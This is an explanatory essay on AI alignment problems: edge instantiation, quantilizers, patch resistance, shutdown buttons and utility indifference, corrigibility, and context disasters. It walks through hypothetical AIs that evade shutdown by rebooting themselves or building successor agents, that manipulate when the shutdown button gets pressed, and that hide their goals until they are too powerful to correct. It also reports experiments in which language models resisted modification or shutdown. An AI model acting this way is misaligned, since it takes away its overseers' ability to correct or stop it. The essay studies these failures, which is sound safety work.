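*Unforeseen maximum* takes its example from a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, argued that no goal for an AI would be better, or more moral, than making steady progress in compressing its sensory data. He expected this goal to motivate science and art, because a system that discovers a pattern can store the same data in less space. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt long, monotonous streams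 of 1s and 0s and later reveal the key. An encrypted stream looks like noise and can't be compressed until the AI gets the key, which lets it reduce the whole stream to a short description. The AI would then score an enormous gain without having learned anything of interest.

Edge instantiation is an even narrower idea, because it predicts where the unforeseen maximum will be. A maximizer picks the reading of its goal that scores highest, and the highest score usually requires pushing something to its limit, as when Hibbard's smiling faces shrink to the size of molecules. If the goal were merely ambiguous, an AI might pick any possible reading, roughly as the Outcome Pump does, and many of those readings would be ordinary.

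### A timetable with no playtime

Linear programming, a standard method for allocating limited resources, shows how this happens. Suppose an AI plans the 30 hours of a school week. It assigns m hours to maths, r hours to reading and p hours to play. Each hour of maths adds 3 marks to the school's exam score, each hour of reading adds 2, and the school has enough maths teachers for 20 hours. The problem is then:

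maximize 3m + 2r, subject to m + r + p = 30, m ≤ 20, and m, r, p ≥ 0

A head teacher might plan a week with 12 hours of maths, 12 of reading and 6 of play, which scores 60. The AI plans 20 hours of maths, 10 of reading and no play, which scores 80.

On a graph of m against r, the permitted timetables fill a four-sided shape. Its corners are (0, 0), (20, 0), (20, 10) and (0, 30), and they score 0, 60, 80 and 60. From any point inside the shape, turning an hour of play into maths gains 3 marks. That gain never falls, so the AI has no reason to stop before it runs out of hours or teachers. Once no play is left, the AI still gains a mark for every hour it moves from reading to maths, until maths reaches its limit of 20 hours. Because the score is linear, some corner always scores at least as high as every other point in the shape.

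The AI abolished play because play earns no marks and takes up hours that maths and reading could use. Arbital credits the general observation to Stuart Russell without giving a source, but Russell made it in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for Edge.org in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier's piece dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a new version of old religious ideas. Russell considered a system whose objective depends on only k of n variables, and wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. In the timetable, n is 3, k is 2, and the unconstrained variable is play.

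Russell's "often" is important, because the effect has conditions. Play disappears only because it competes with lessons for time. The score also omits the colour of the classroom walls, but the colour doesn't use up any hours, so the AI has no reason to prefer one over another. Play would also survive if it helped pupils concentrate enough to earn marks. Diminishing returns moderate only the things the score counts. If the score were √m + √r, the AI would choose a moderate 15 hours of each subject, but it would still schedule no play.

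*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises a further doubt about Russell's remark. It accepts that maximizing a quantity is likely to have extreme side effects if the quantity reaches values that would never occur naturally. Such side effects are less obvious when the system only has to bring the quantity to a plausible value. As the title indicates, though, a system that tries to hit a modest target as reliably as possible can also be dangerous. Yudkowsky's next example has the same difficulty.

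### The cauldron

Yudkowsky adapts the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted helper fetches water and will not stop. In his version, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and shut down, but it floods the workplace. In the simplest case, the agent's utility function rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than 4.

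A designer who foresaw the flood might forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, which leaves room for four ten-litre buckets of water weighing about 40 kilograms. The agent stays within this limit by building small subagents, which build more agents, which flood the workplace. The designer limited the agent's own movements because they are easy to measure, but the harm came from the amount of water on the floor. A limit has to apply to the effect people fear, however the agent might cause it.

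The designer might then blame the reward for extra water and switch to a yes-or-no goal that scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. No outcome can now score above 1, but the agent maximizes expected utility, which for such a goal equals the probability of success. Four buckets might leave the cauldron full with a probability of 99.9 per cent, since somebody could still knock it over or the agent could break down. If the agent builds copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, the probability rises to 99.99 per cent. The agent therefore builds the copies, because capping the score does not limit how much effort it will spend to make success more likely.

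The gain in this case is only 0.0009, so a small penalty for effort would cancel it. If building each copy reduced the agent's utility by 0.001, it would stop at four buckets. Extreme plans score best here because nothing in the score counts against them, whereas many practical systems have running costs. But a penalty for building copies is just another term in the score, and the agent would still accept any side effect that the score doesn't penalize.

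Another approach is to make the agent a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s. Suppose the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Using four buckets meets that threshold, but so does flooding the room. The agent has no reason to prefer either plan, so the outcome depends on which acceptable plan its search produces.

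Yudkowsky points out that one optimizing stage anywhere in that search could determine which plan the agent chooses. For example, if the part that proposes plans tries to use as little disk space as possible, it might propose a program that pours water forever, which may well be shorter than one that counts to four and stops. The satisficer could also build a subagent that maximizes expected utility, since a maximizer would easily reach 0.999. Researchers at MIRI had proved that, with some surprising caveats, a satisficer can approve a successor that is also a satisficer, but the proof doesn't rule out other successors.

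How worrying this is depends on how the agent searches for plans. An agent that tried familiar plans first and stopped at the first one that was good enough would carry four buckets. The order in which a satisficer considers plans might therefore make it safe, even though its threshold does not.

### Full coverage, low impact and limited optimization

Yudkowsky concludes that designers of powerful agents need at least one of three things, unless they find some other way out. The first is full coverage, meaning a utility function that includes everything people care about, so that no variable that matters is left unconstrained. The school's AI would need terms for play, friendship, sleep, and whatever else a timetable could damage. If what people want has no short description, writing such a function is a very large job. *Unforeseen maximum* suggests reducing it by giving the AI a task of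 limited scope, for which only part of V is relevant.

A low-impact agent would instead prefer plans that change less of the world, including the many things people have no strong feelings about. Its designers would not need to list what is valuable, since a flood changes far more than four buckets of water do. They would need a measure of change, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody knew a formula that plausibly had the right meaning. Researchers have since proposed several, including attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. Even a perfect measure would miss strange solutions that have small effects. For example, an AI with the goal of reducing complaints to a council might remove the complaints form from the council's website.

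The remaining approach is limited optimization, also called mild optimization, which means building an agent that does not try so hard at any stage of its thinking. The satisficer was an attempt at this. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, mildness alone is insufficient because a plan with an adequate score under U can still be bad by V's standard. Choosing less aggressively helps only if most of the remaining plans are good.

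### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, designed a kind of agent she called a quantilizer, which draws its plans from a source people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the proposal. The agent's designers choose a base distribution γ over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent.

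Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the rule out in full. Every action above the cut-off has the probability

Q(a) = γ(a) / q

The action at the cut-off receives the remaining probability, and every action below it receives zero. If q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches 0, it chooses the best-scoring action that people ever take.

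The safety argument rests on the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the utility function fails to count, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is thus at most 10 times that of letting people act, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the designers don't know which actions carry the hidden costs. This helps because strong optimization of a proxy tends to select cases where the proxy overstates true value, a tendency Yudkowsky called Goodhart's Curse.

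Invented numbers for the cauldron show how much damage can come with a small gain in the chance of filling it. Suppose that of 10,000 people asked to fill it, 2,000 do nothing, 3,000 stop after two buckets, 4,500 carry four buckets, 499 carry four and come back later to top it up, and one floods the room. The chance that the cauldron ends up full is 99 per cent with four buckets, 99.9 per cent with topping up, 99.99 per cent with the flood, and zero otherwise. The flood does £100,000 of damage, which the utility function doesn't count, and the other actions do none.

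| Who chooses | Chance of a flood | Chance of a full cauldron | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person drawn at random | 0.01% | 49.55% | £10 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.1% | 99.45% | £100 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1% | 99.90% | £1,000 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 99.99% | £100,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 1,000 people in the ranking: the one who floods the room, the 499 who top up, and 500 of those who carry four buckets. It gets nearly all the available benefit with a thousandth of the maximizer's expected damage. Reducing q to 0.01 adds less than half a percentage point of benefit and multiplies the expected damage by ten.

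A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer as a subagent. Building one is a good way to reach a threshold, but a person would rarely do it, so it has a low probability under γ, and the quantilizer can raise that probability by at most a factor of 1/q.

Taylor proved that no agent under the same kind of restriction does better than a quantilizer. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* explains why. If the designers cap each action at t times the probability that people take it, they get the most utility by raising the best-scoring actions to that cap, starting from the top, until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. Carey also notes that an agent with any chance of taking an action that people never take has no guarantee, because γ gives no evidence about how harmful such an action is.

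### Where quantilizers fall short

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on γ, as MIRI acknowledged in its announcement. This also follows from the bound, since ten times an unacceptable risk is also unacceptable. If people's ordinary actions already carried an expected hidden cost of £50,000, the guarantee would be worth very little. A distribution unrelated to human habits is not reassuring either. The decision rules analysed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) include quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely.

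Repeated choices weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and people take each one 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. They cause the disaster once in a million attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately may take each one 10 per cent of the time and cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, 1,000 times as often as people do. Choosing the whole sequence at once would restore the bound of 10 times, but the designers would then need a trustworthy distribution over whole sequences. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilization to an agent that acts over many steps and whose reward signal may be wrong. It left open how such an agent could set its own cut-off as it learns.

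The assumption about hidden costs is also strict, because it allows no hidden benefits. Carey divides true performance into the stated reward U and an implicit reward, which the designers did not write down. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k when people act, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected U minus k/q. If the implicit reward can be as high as a positive number c, the guarantee drops by a further c(1 − q)/q, or 9c for a 0.1-quantilizer, because the unstated benefits of common actions can offset the unstated harm of rare ones in the average. If the implicit reward has no upper limit, only pure imitation still has a guarantee.

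Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the proxy was deliberately wrong. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finishing line but earned proxy reward for being further to the right. In another, a one-legged hopper earned proxy reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a fault. Agents trained only to maximize the proxy kept the car on the right-hand hill, made the hopper lean forward and fall over, and trapped the pinball. Quantilizers, which Carey trained to imitate the better-scoring human demonstrations, beat these agents on true performance in all three tasks.

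Plain imitation was harder to beat. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly outperformed it on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three for which the theory gave any guarantee. Carey's abstract overstates the results by saying that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. The experiment used five training runs per method and fairly simple games. It supports the claim that staying close to human behaviour limits the damage from a bad proxy, but only slightly supports the claim that quantilizing adds much to imitation.

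*Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar conclusion by argument. A generative model trained on human behaviour could supply γ, but the post sees little advantage in quantilizing on top of it, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since picking an action from the top thousandth of γ means drawing about a thousand samples and discarding nearly all of them. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an attempt to do without a utility function altogether, on the grounds that quantilizers still rely on a proxy.

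### Where the best option lies and where it moves

Edge instantiation is easy to confuse with the nearest unblocked strategy, partly because the cauldron example involves both. Suppose parents complain about the timetable and the school requires at least five hours of play. The AI now schedules 20 hours of maths, 5 of reading and exactly 5 of play, for a score of 70. If pupils learn least on Fridays, it puts all the play on Friday. Edge instantiation explains why the best-scoring timetable had no play before the rule and only the minimum after it. The nearest unblocked strategy describes how the AI moves from the first timetable to the second, keeping as much of the old plan as the rule allows.

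Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy can each occur without the other. The sellers who replaced mephedrone with naphyrone chose a close substitute that was no more extreme. An agent that floods a workplace on its first day has found an extreme solution before anyone has banned anything.

If designers ban more actions, the best remaining option will still lie on some boundary, as edge instantiation predicts, and a maximizer will choose it with certainty. A quantilizer's behaviour would change less. If the designers removed flooding from γ, every other action would become only slightly more likely. At q = 0.1, a destructive substitute chosen by one person in 10,000 would still have a probability of only about 0.1 per cent.

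## Patch resistance: two reasons a fixed problem returns

Some fixes hold, as Whidden's did in Pokémon Red, but Arbital's *Patch resistance* is about problems that tend to return. Calling a problem patch-resistant means predicting that most simple solutions will fail to resolve it and will just recreate it somewhere else. This prediction doesn't rule out a less simple solution.

An earlier definition, included in the revision text on LessWrong, made this clearer by treating patch resistance as relative to the current state of the art. Its example is a person who believes that an advanced AI could have a goal system covering everything people care about, that such a system would prevent most nearest-unblocked-strategy problems, and that nobody yet knows how to build one. This person would call the problem patch-resistant only until somebody learned to build the system. The final version omits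 the state of the art, which makes the claim harder to test, because a defender can always say that a fix that worked wasn't a simple one.

According to Arbital, most alleged cases of patch resistance come from either instrumental convergence or complexity of value.

### The shutdown button

Suppose programmers write a shutdown function into an AI's code so that they can switch it off. Once the AI can modify itself, it deletes the function, because it can achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. The programmers subtract a million points from the AI's utility if it deletes or disables the function. The AI leaves the function alone and writes another that reboots the AI after a shutdown. The programmers then subtract a million points if the AI continues operating after a shutdown, so it builds a separate agent to pursue its goals while it is technically switched off.

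The AI avoids shutdown because it can do more while it (or something like it) is running, and none of the penalties changes that. An AI with almost any goal would have the same reason. In the happiness example, the programmers had chosen a bad measure, but an AI with the harmless goal of proving theorems would also do better by getting around the shutdown button.

### Simple descriptions of value

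Complexity of value causes trouble even when the programmers replace the goal instead of adding a ban. In Arbital's second sequence, they notice that happy people smile, so they tell the AI to increase smiling. It proposes to pull people's lips into place with metal pins. When they reward the brain states that usually produce smiles, the AI proposes heroin and then the brain's own opiates, much as in the happiness example. Finally, they specify that happiness must come from events that naturally cause it, and the AI proposes to put everyone in a simulated world like the one in *The Matrix*.

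Each description works in ordinary life because the things people value tend to occur together. People who smile a lot are often healthy, free and among friends. An AI searching for the most smiling gives up the rest wherever that raises the score, just as the school's AI gave up play. Each new description requires something different, so maximizing it sacrifices something different. People lose pleasure with the pins, health with heroin, and contact with the real world in the simulation.

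A few corrections might not be enough when a good outcome depends on many features. If there are 20 independent features and a description has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. This low chance matters only if one wrong feature ruins the outcome, a premise Yudkowsky calls the fragility of value. If a few wrong features made the outcome only a little worse, repeated patching could produce something good enough.

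### Utility indifference

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong studied the shutdown button mathematically. They rejected penalties for deceiving the programmers, because a penalty only gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They argued that building a system that runs this search is a mistake even if the search fails. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

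They looked instead for a utility function that would give the agent no reason to resist. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. U_N represents its normal goal, and U_S rewards shutting down. A combination of the two should meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
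3. It has no incentive to cause the button to be pressed.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. If shutting down is worth 2 points, the agent expects 6, so it would give up 1 point to make sure that nobody presses the button and end up with 9. If shutting down is worth 20 points, it expects 15 and can raise this to 20 by making sure that somebody does. Setting the value of shutdown at 10 removes both incentives, but only until the value of normal work changes. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, normal work may become worth more than shutdown, which gives the agent a reason to prevent the press again.

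Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps the two values equal as circumstances change. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second cancels what it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore the same in both cases:

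E[U | a] = E[U_N | no press, a]

The agent won't give up any U_N just to change the probability of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is fixed, so the agent gets the most utility by shutting down.

This method fails the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. In the invented numbers below, the agent loses 1 point of normal work by making the machines obey the button.

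| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 9 | 10 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 9 | 1,010 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9 | 10 |

The correction compensates the agent for the full 1,000-point loss, so the agent saves 1 point and lets the machines ignore the button. It would do the same to save a thousandth of a point. Unlike Arbital's AI, this agent isn't trying to defeat the button, but it won't give up any points to keep the button working. In both cases, something the AI built keeps running after the shutdown.

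The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, its expected utility rises to 10, because the formula counts only cases in which the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin has landed heads. An agent that can't reach the button might threaten to do damage after bad news so that people press the button.

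Soares and colleagues thought that treating hypothetical cases differently might solve the problem with the coin. The failure with the machinery seemed harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids that failure, but it makes agents take bad gambles and act as if they had false beliefs.

This is better evidence of patch resistance than the reboot story, because utility indifference was an attempt to remove the incentive itself, and a related problem still appeared. It doesn't prove that no solution exists. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the results follow directly from expected-utility maximization, so they may not apply to other kinds of agent. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* traces the difficulty to people wanting an agent that won't spend resources either to get the button pressed or to keep it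 unpressed. That behaviour implies incomplete preferences, whereas a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes.

### Burglars and earthquakes

Arbital compares patch resistance to an old problem in AI research. Suppose burglars and earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm. If the alarm sounds, there is probably a burglar, but if there has also been an earthquake, there probably isn't. Ordinary logic cannot withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. Researchers therefore devised "nonmonotonic" logics that could do this, but according to Arbital they needed an endless supply of special cases.

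A Bayesian network, which records how likely each event is and what causes what, handles this case without exceptions. Suppose that on a given night the chance of a burglary is 1 per cent and the chance of an earthquake is 0.1 per cent, that the two are independent, and that the alarm sounds if and only if at least one of them happens. When it sounds, the chance of a burglary is 0.01/0.01099, or about 91 per cent. News of an earthquake reduces this to 1 per cent, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. If the owners get a cat that can also set off the alarm, the programmer adds the cat to the network and the other conclusions adjust.

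The special cases multiplied because the researchers' methods did not represent the structure of the problem. Arbital suggests that when people want to yell at an AI for lacking common sense, there is probably a similar mismatch between the method and the problem, and that the next patch will lead to another silly answer.

The comparison doesn't show that human values are equally hard to capture. Reasoning about causes turned out to have a compact structure, while the complexity of value thesis implies that human values don't. Language models have learned a good deal of common sense from text without anyone writing down a compact theory of it, so a method that learns many details at once may solve a problem that handwritten exceptions can't.

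### Problems with a common core

Arbital's *Correlated coverage* describes the kind of domain in which designers can hope to stop patching. Coverage is correlated if an AI that handles many problems in a domain the way people want will probably handle the rest that way too. The main example is working out what is true. Evolution shaped human brains to identify poisonous plants and scheming rivals, but those brains later discovered general relativity. The article's explanation is that both tasks use roughly the same principle of starting with simple hypotheses and updating them on evidence.

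Values are thought to lack such a core. An AI might decide 1,000 issues correctly because they all depend on the same 12 aspects of what people want, then get the next one wrong because it depends on a thirteenth. If 1,000 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, designers can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But that estimate applies only to further decisions from the same source, and a more capable AI will face different ones.

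Arbital therefore recommends looking for safety properties that might have a core even though values don't. One candidate is low impact, because "avoid changing too much" may be simpler than "avoid making anything worse". Another is doing what a person asks while avoiding consequences the person might not accept. Corrigibility is a third, since an agent that sincerely wanted to let others correct it might not need a separate rule for each safety measure. If the AI handled 100 problems correctly and then another 1,000 without further adjustment, and its designers could see a single idea behind the answers, they might not need to adjust it again.

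Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, he argued that earlier proposals had treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, which then gave the AI reasons to resist shutdown. His approach would remove the source of that resistance, like taking the heating coil out of the toaster. Almost no one has tested the approach, and Harms calls it extremely dangerous.

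Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. People would put barriers in front of a shutdown button and remove them when the AI had finished its tasks. An AI that got past the barriers early would switch itself off. This reverses the usual incentive to avoid shutdown. But as Soares and colleagues had already pointed out, an agent that wants to shut down and can't reach the button may do harm so that people press it.

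### Predicting difficulties in advance

Most of these claims are predictions about machines that did not yet exist. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* defends making such predictions because some failures may appear only with greater capability, when it could be too late to learn from them. One predicted failure is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to. If even one such turn is real, someone has to anticipate it.

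The article, an unfinished draft, reports no real arguments against the method in the literature but predicts that critics will call the method too pessimistic or ungrounded in reality. Its reply is that people are on record as being far too optimistic, followed by a note to find three prestigious examples. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of pessimism but not to the charge of being ungrounded, because other people's overconfidence can't show which predicted difficulties are real. In a comment, a reader asks for an explicit model of the capabilities at which a given problem would cause catastrophic trouble, which would be more useful and would also help to define the problem.

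Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they had anticipated the first fixes researchers would try once AI systems resisted changes to their goals, and had worked out how those fixes would fail. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus resisted modification of its preferences, and say that well-informed people already expected this in the 2000s. MIRI had also run workshops on the shutdown problem, where mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, found no really good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory.

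*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints this material alongside the argument that corrigibility is "anti-natural". Solving hard problems involves finding ways around obstacles, and the same thinking can find ways around a programmer's safeguards. The post also mentions that an earlier draft gave technical intuitions from this research as the real reason for the authors' strong confidence, but outsiders cannot easily check those intuitions.

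A commenter on the post objects that, in later work on the behaviour seen in Claude 3 Opus, differences in capability mostly didn't explain which models showed it. The commenter also cites an investigation that attributed models' apparent shutdown resistance in Palisade Research's tests to confusion about the instructions. A Palisade employee replies that confusion doesn't fully explain the results, because models sometimes subverted shutdown even when the instructions stated explicitly what took priority.

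Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object more broadly that nobody can falsify a theory that predicts how superintelligent systems will behave but makes no testable predictions about earlier ones. They also point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them and patched the problems it observed. They expect this to continue as AI systems pass through intermediate stages, when the systems can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world.

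Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system people can safely test is in a different position from one that could really take over. They compare such testing to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to learn how he would run a country. Barnett and colleagues are right that this makes the theory hard to test, but the successful patches they cite come from conditions where both sides expect patching to be easiest.

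The dispute continued in 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's *nicholas decker in hell* quoted the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers patch small problems without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. The comparison suits faults that have no purpose behind them, such as a damaged wing, but the AI in the shutdown story has a reason to look for another way to keep running when one is blocked.

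*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes a middle position. It expresses optimism about training away faults that developers can easily detect, including reward hacking, but raises the concern that alignment may turn out to be harder than fixing such faults. In the shutdown story, the programmers notice every evasion until the AI builds another agent, and they could patch that evasion only if they found it.

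## Context disaster: when good behaviour in testing does not carry over

In the shutdown story, each patch works until the AI finds another way to keep running. Programmers who tested the AI between two of these discoveries would see it behave well. Arbital's *Context disaster* is about how much they could conclude from that. A context disaster occurs when an AI behaves well during development but produces bad outcomes once it is more capable or less constrained. The AI now makes decisions in different circumstances, but the concept assumes that it still makes them in the same way.

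### Two barrels

Arbital compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from barrel A support a statistical guarantee about further draws from that barrel, but not about draws from barrel B. Observing an AI in development is like drawing from barrel A, and observing the same AI after it has become smarter or left the laboratory is like drawing from barrel B.

Some overlap between the barrels helps only a little. Suppose tests show that an AI makes mistakes in at most 0.3 per cent of situations like the tested ones, and that 90 per cent of the situations it meets after release are like those. Its overall error rate could still be as high as

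0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.3%

because the tests guarantee nothing about the remaining tenth.

The tests can still be useful evidence without providing a guarantee. Measurements of the electron's mass before 1 January 2017 could not logically guarantee its mass afterwards, but nobody had any reason to expect a change. Arbital therefore accepts that people who distrust the tests need a specific reason to think the two barrels differ, and claims that there are several. It says that people who expect alignment to be difficult would rate the surprise that a context disaster would justify at around 1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

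Testing can also fail in more ordinary ways. Engineers might plan to watch AIs while they are weak, discard those that misbehave, and let only the rest become powerful. Arbital compares this plan to trying to get a sorting program by generating random code and discarding whatever doesn't sort. The fastest project may not be careful enough to carry out the plan, and if every candidate fails, tired engineers may lower their standards. An AI might also influence the outside world through the people watching it, become powerful before anyone has tested it, or modify itself before it is smart enough to foresee the results. A context disaster can happen even if the engineers avoid all these problems.

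### More options, treacherous turns and heavier computation

Arbital illustrates the problem with a deliberately simple story. Programmers train an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by performing its tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and learns that tickling people makes them smile, so the programmers change its goal to exclude that kind of smile. It then reads Wikipedia and realises that heroin would make people extremely happy, by its utility function's definition of happiness.

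So far, the story illustrates what Arbital calls "more options, more problems". The AI's preferred option was good when it had few to choose from, but having more options led it to prefer a bad one. While it was behaving well, the AI had not yet thought of heroin, so it was not hiding anything.

Yudkowsky (2006) had already applied this reasoning to learned goals in *Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard. In his example, a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, so its trainers never get the chance to teach it that such faces don't count. Once it can make them, their number outweighs any frowns from its makers.

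In the story, the AI then remembers how the programmers reacted to the tickling and predicts that they would edit its goal again if it gave anyone heroin. It therefore behaves as reassuringly as it can until nobody can stop it, a pattern known as a treacherous turn.

Some invented numbers show why waiting can be attractive. Suppose ordinary helpfulness is worth 200 points to the AI over its lifetime. Giving people heroin now would add 50 points before the programmers intervened, for a total of 250. If the AI waits and becomes too powerful to edit, it gets 10,000 points, and if it waits and never becomes that powerful, it gets 200. With a probability p of success, waiting is better when

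10,000p + 200(1 − p) > 250

This requires a p of only about 0.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the AI values future happiness as much as immediate happiness. An impatient AI would take the 50 points and reveal its goal.

Bostrom, who coined the term "treacherous turn", uses it more broadly than Arbital does. *Superintelligence*, in the excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. The AI gives helpful answers and makes money until it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Bostrom counts this as a treacherous turn whether or not the AI hides the idea for a while, but Arbital would classify the version without concealment under "more options".

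The AI in Bostrom's scenario could advance its goal without surviving. It might deliberately malfunction in a way that convinces its engineers they have learned something important, so that they put more trust in their next system, which has a similar goal. Bostrom also imagines years in which smarter cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots hit fewer civilians. People would reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, but all their evidence would come from machines too weak to gain anything by turning on them.

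Arbital's remaining category, "revving into the red", covers failures that come from heavier computation or stronger optimization inside the AI and don't fit the other two. In one example, an AI assigns higher probabilities to simpler explanations of the universe. During development it considers only fairly ordinary explanations and acts sensibly. With more computing power, it also considers universes in which its choices affect enormous numbers of people. A one-in-a-million chance of affecting 1,000 lives is an expected 0.001 lives, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of affecting 10²⁰ lives is an expected 100 million. If the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the least likely possibilities dominate the AI's decisions.

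Better factual knowledge might not correct this, since the AI could have every probability right and still give these remote chances more weight than people would want. Another example in this category is an AI whose models of people become so detailed that the models are conscious. The category consists of cases that don't fit elsewhere, so they have no common mechanism that engineers could test for.

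### The conditions in symbols

Arbital partly formalises the difference between failures caused by more options and those caused by a treacherous turn. V measures what people truly value, with 0 set at the value of never running the AI. U is the AI's own utility function. At time t the AI chooses from a narrow policy space Π₁, and at a later time u from a wider one, Π₂. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in Π₁ and Π₂, respectively, that the AI expects to score highest on U. E_Q is an expectation based on the programmers' beliefs, and E_P is one based on the AI's.

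"More options" requires three things:

E_Q,t[V | π₁] > 0

E_P,t[V | π₁] > 0

E_P,u[V | π₂] < 0

At time t, both the programmers and the AI expect its policy to be good for people. At time u, the AI has found a policy that scores better on U but that it expects to be bad for people. As Bostrom pointed out, an AI can know what people want without having that as its goal.

A treacherous turn reverses the second inequality:

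E_P,t[V | π₁] < 0

The numbers below are invented.

| Expectation | More options | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers at time t, about π₁ | +50 | +50 |
| AI at time t, about π₁ | +40 | −1,000 |
| AI at time u, about π₂ | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The programmers have direct access only to their own expectation, which is +50 in both cases. To tell the cases apart at time t, they would have to find out what the AI expects.

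Arbital also gives a more detailed version that separates the period before time u from the whole future. In a treacherous turn, the AI expects its behaviour to be good for people until time u but bad overall. For example, it might expect +10 before time u and −1,010 afterwards, for the total of −1,000 shown in the table.

The programmers' expectation has to be based on the behaviour they see and what they believe about its purpose. If they had a full description of π₁ in the treacherous case, they would know that it later included heroin and would not expect +50.

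An AI that was honest throughout its early tests could become deceptive before the later ones. Suppose it thinks of giving people heroin while the programmers can still edit it. If it doesn't understand how they would react, it starts handing out heroin and they catch it, but if it does understand, it hides its plan.

### Where patching enters

Arbital lists three causes of "more options, more problems": patching, goals learned from data that covered only the early options, and Goodhart's Curse, which is related to what statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

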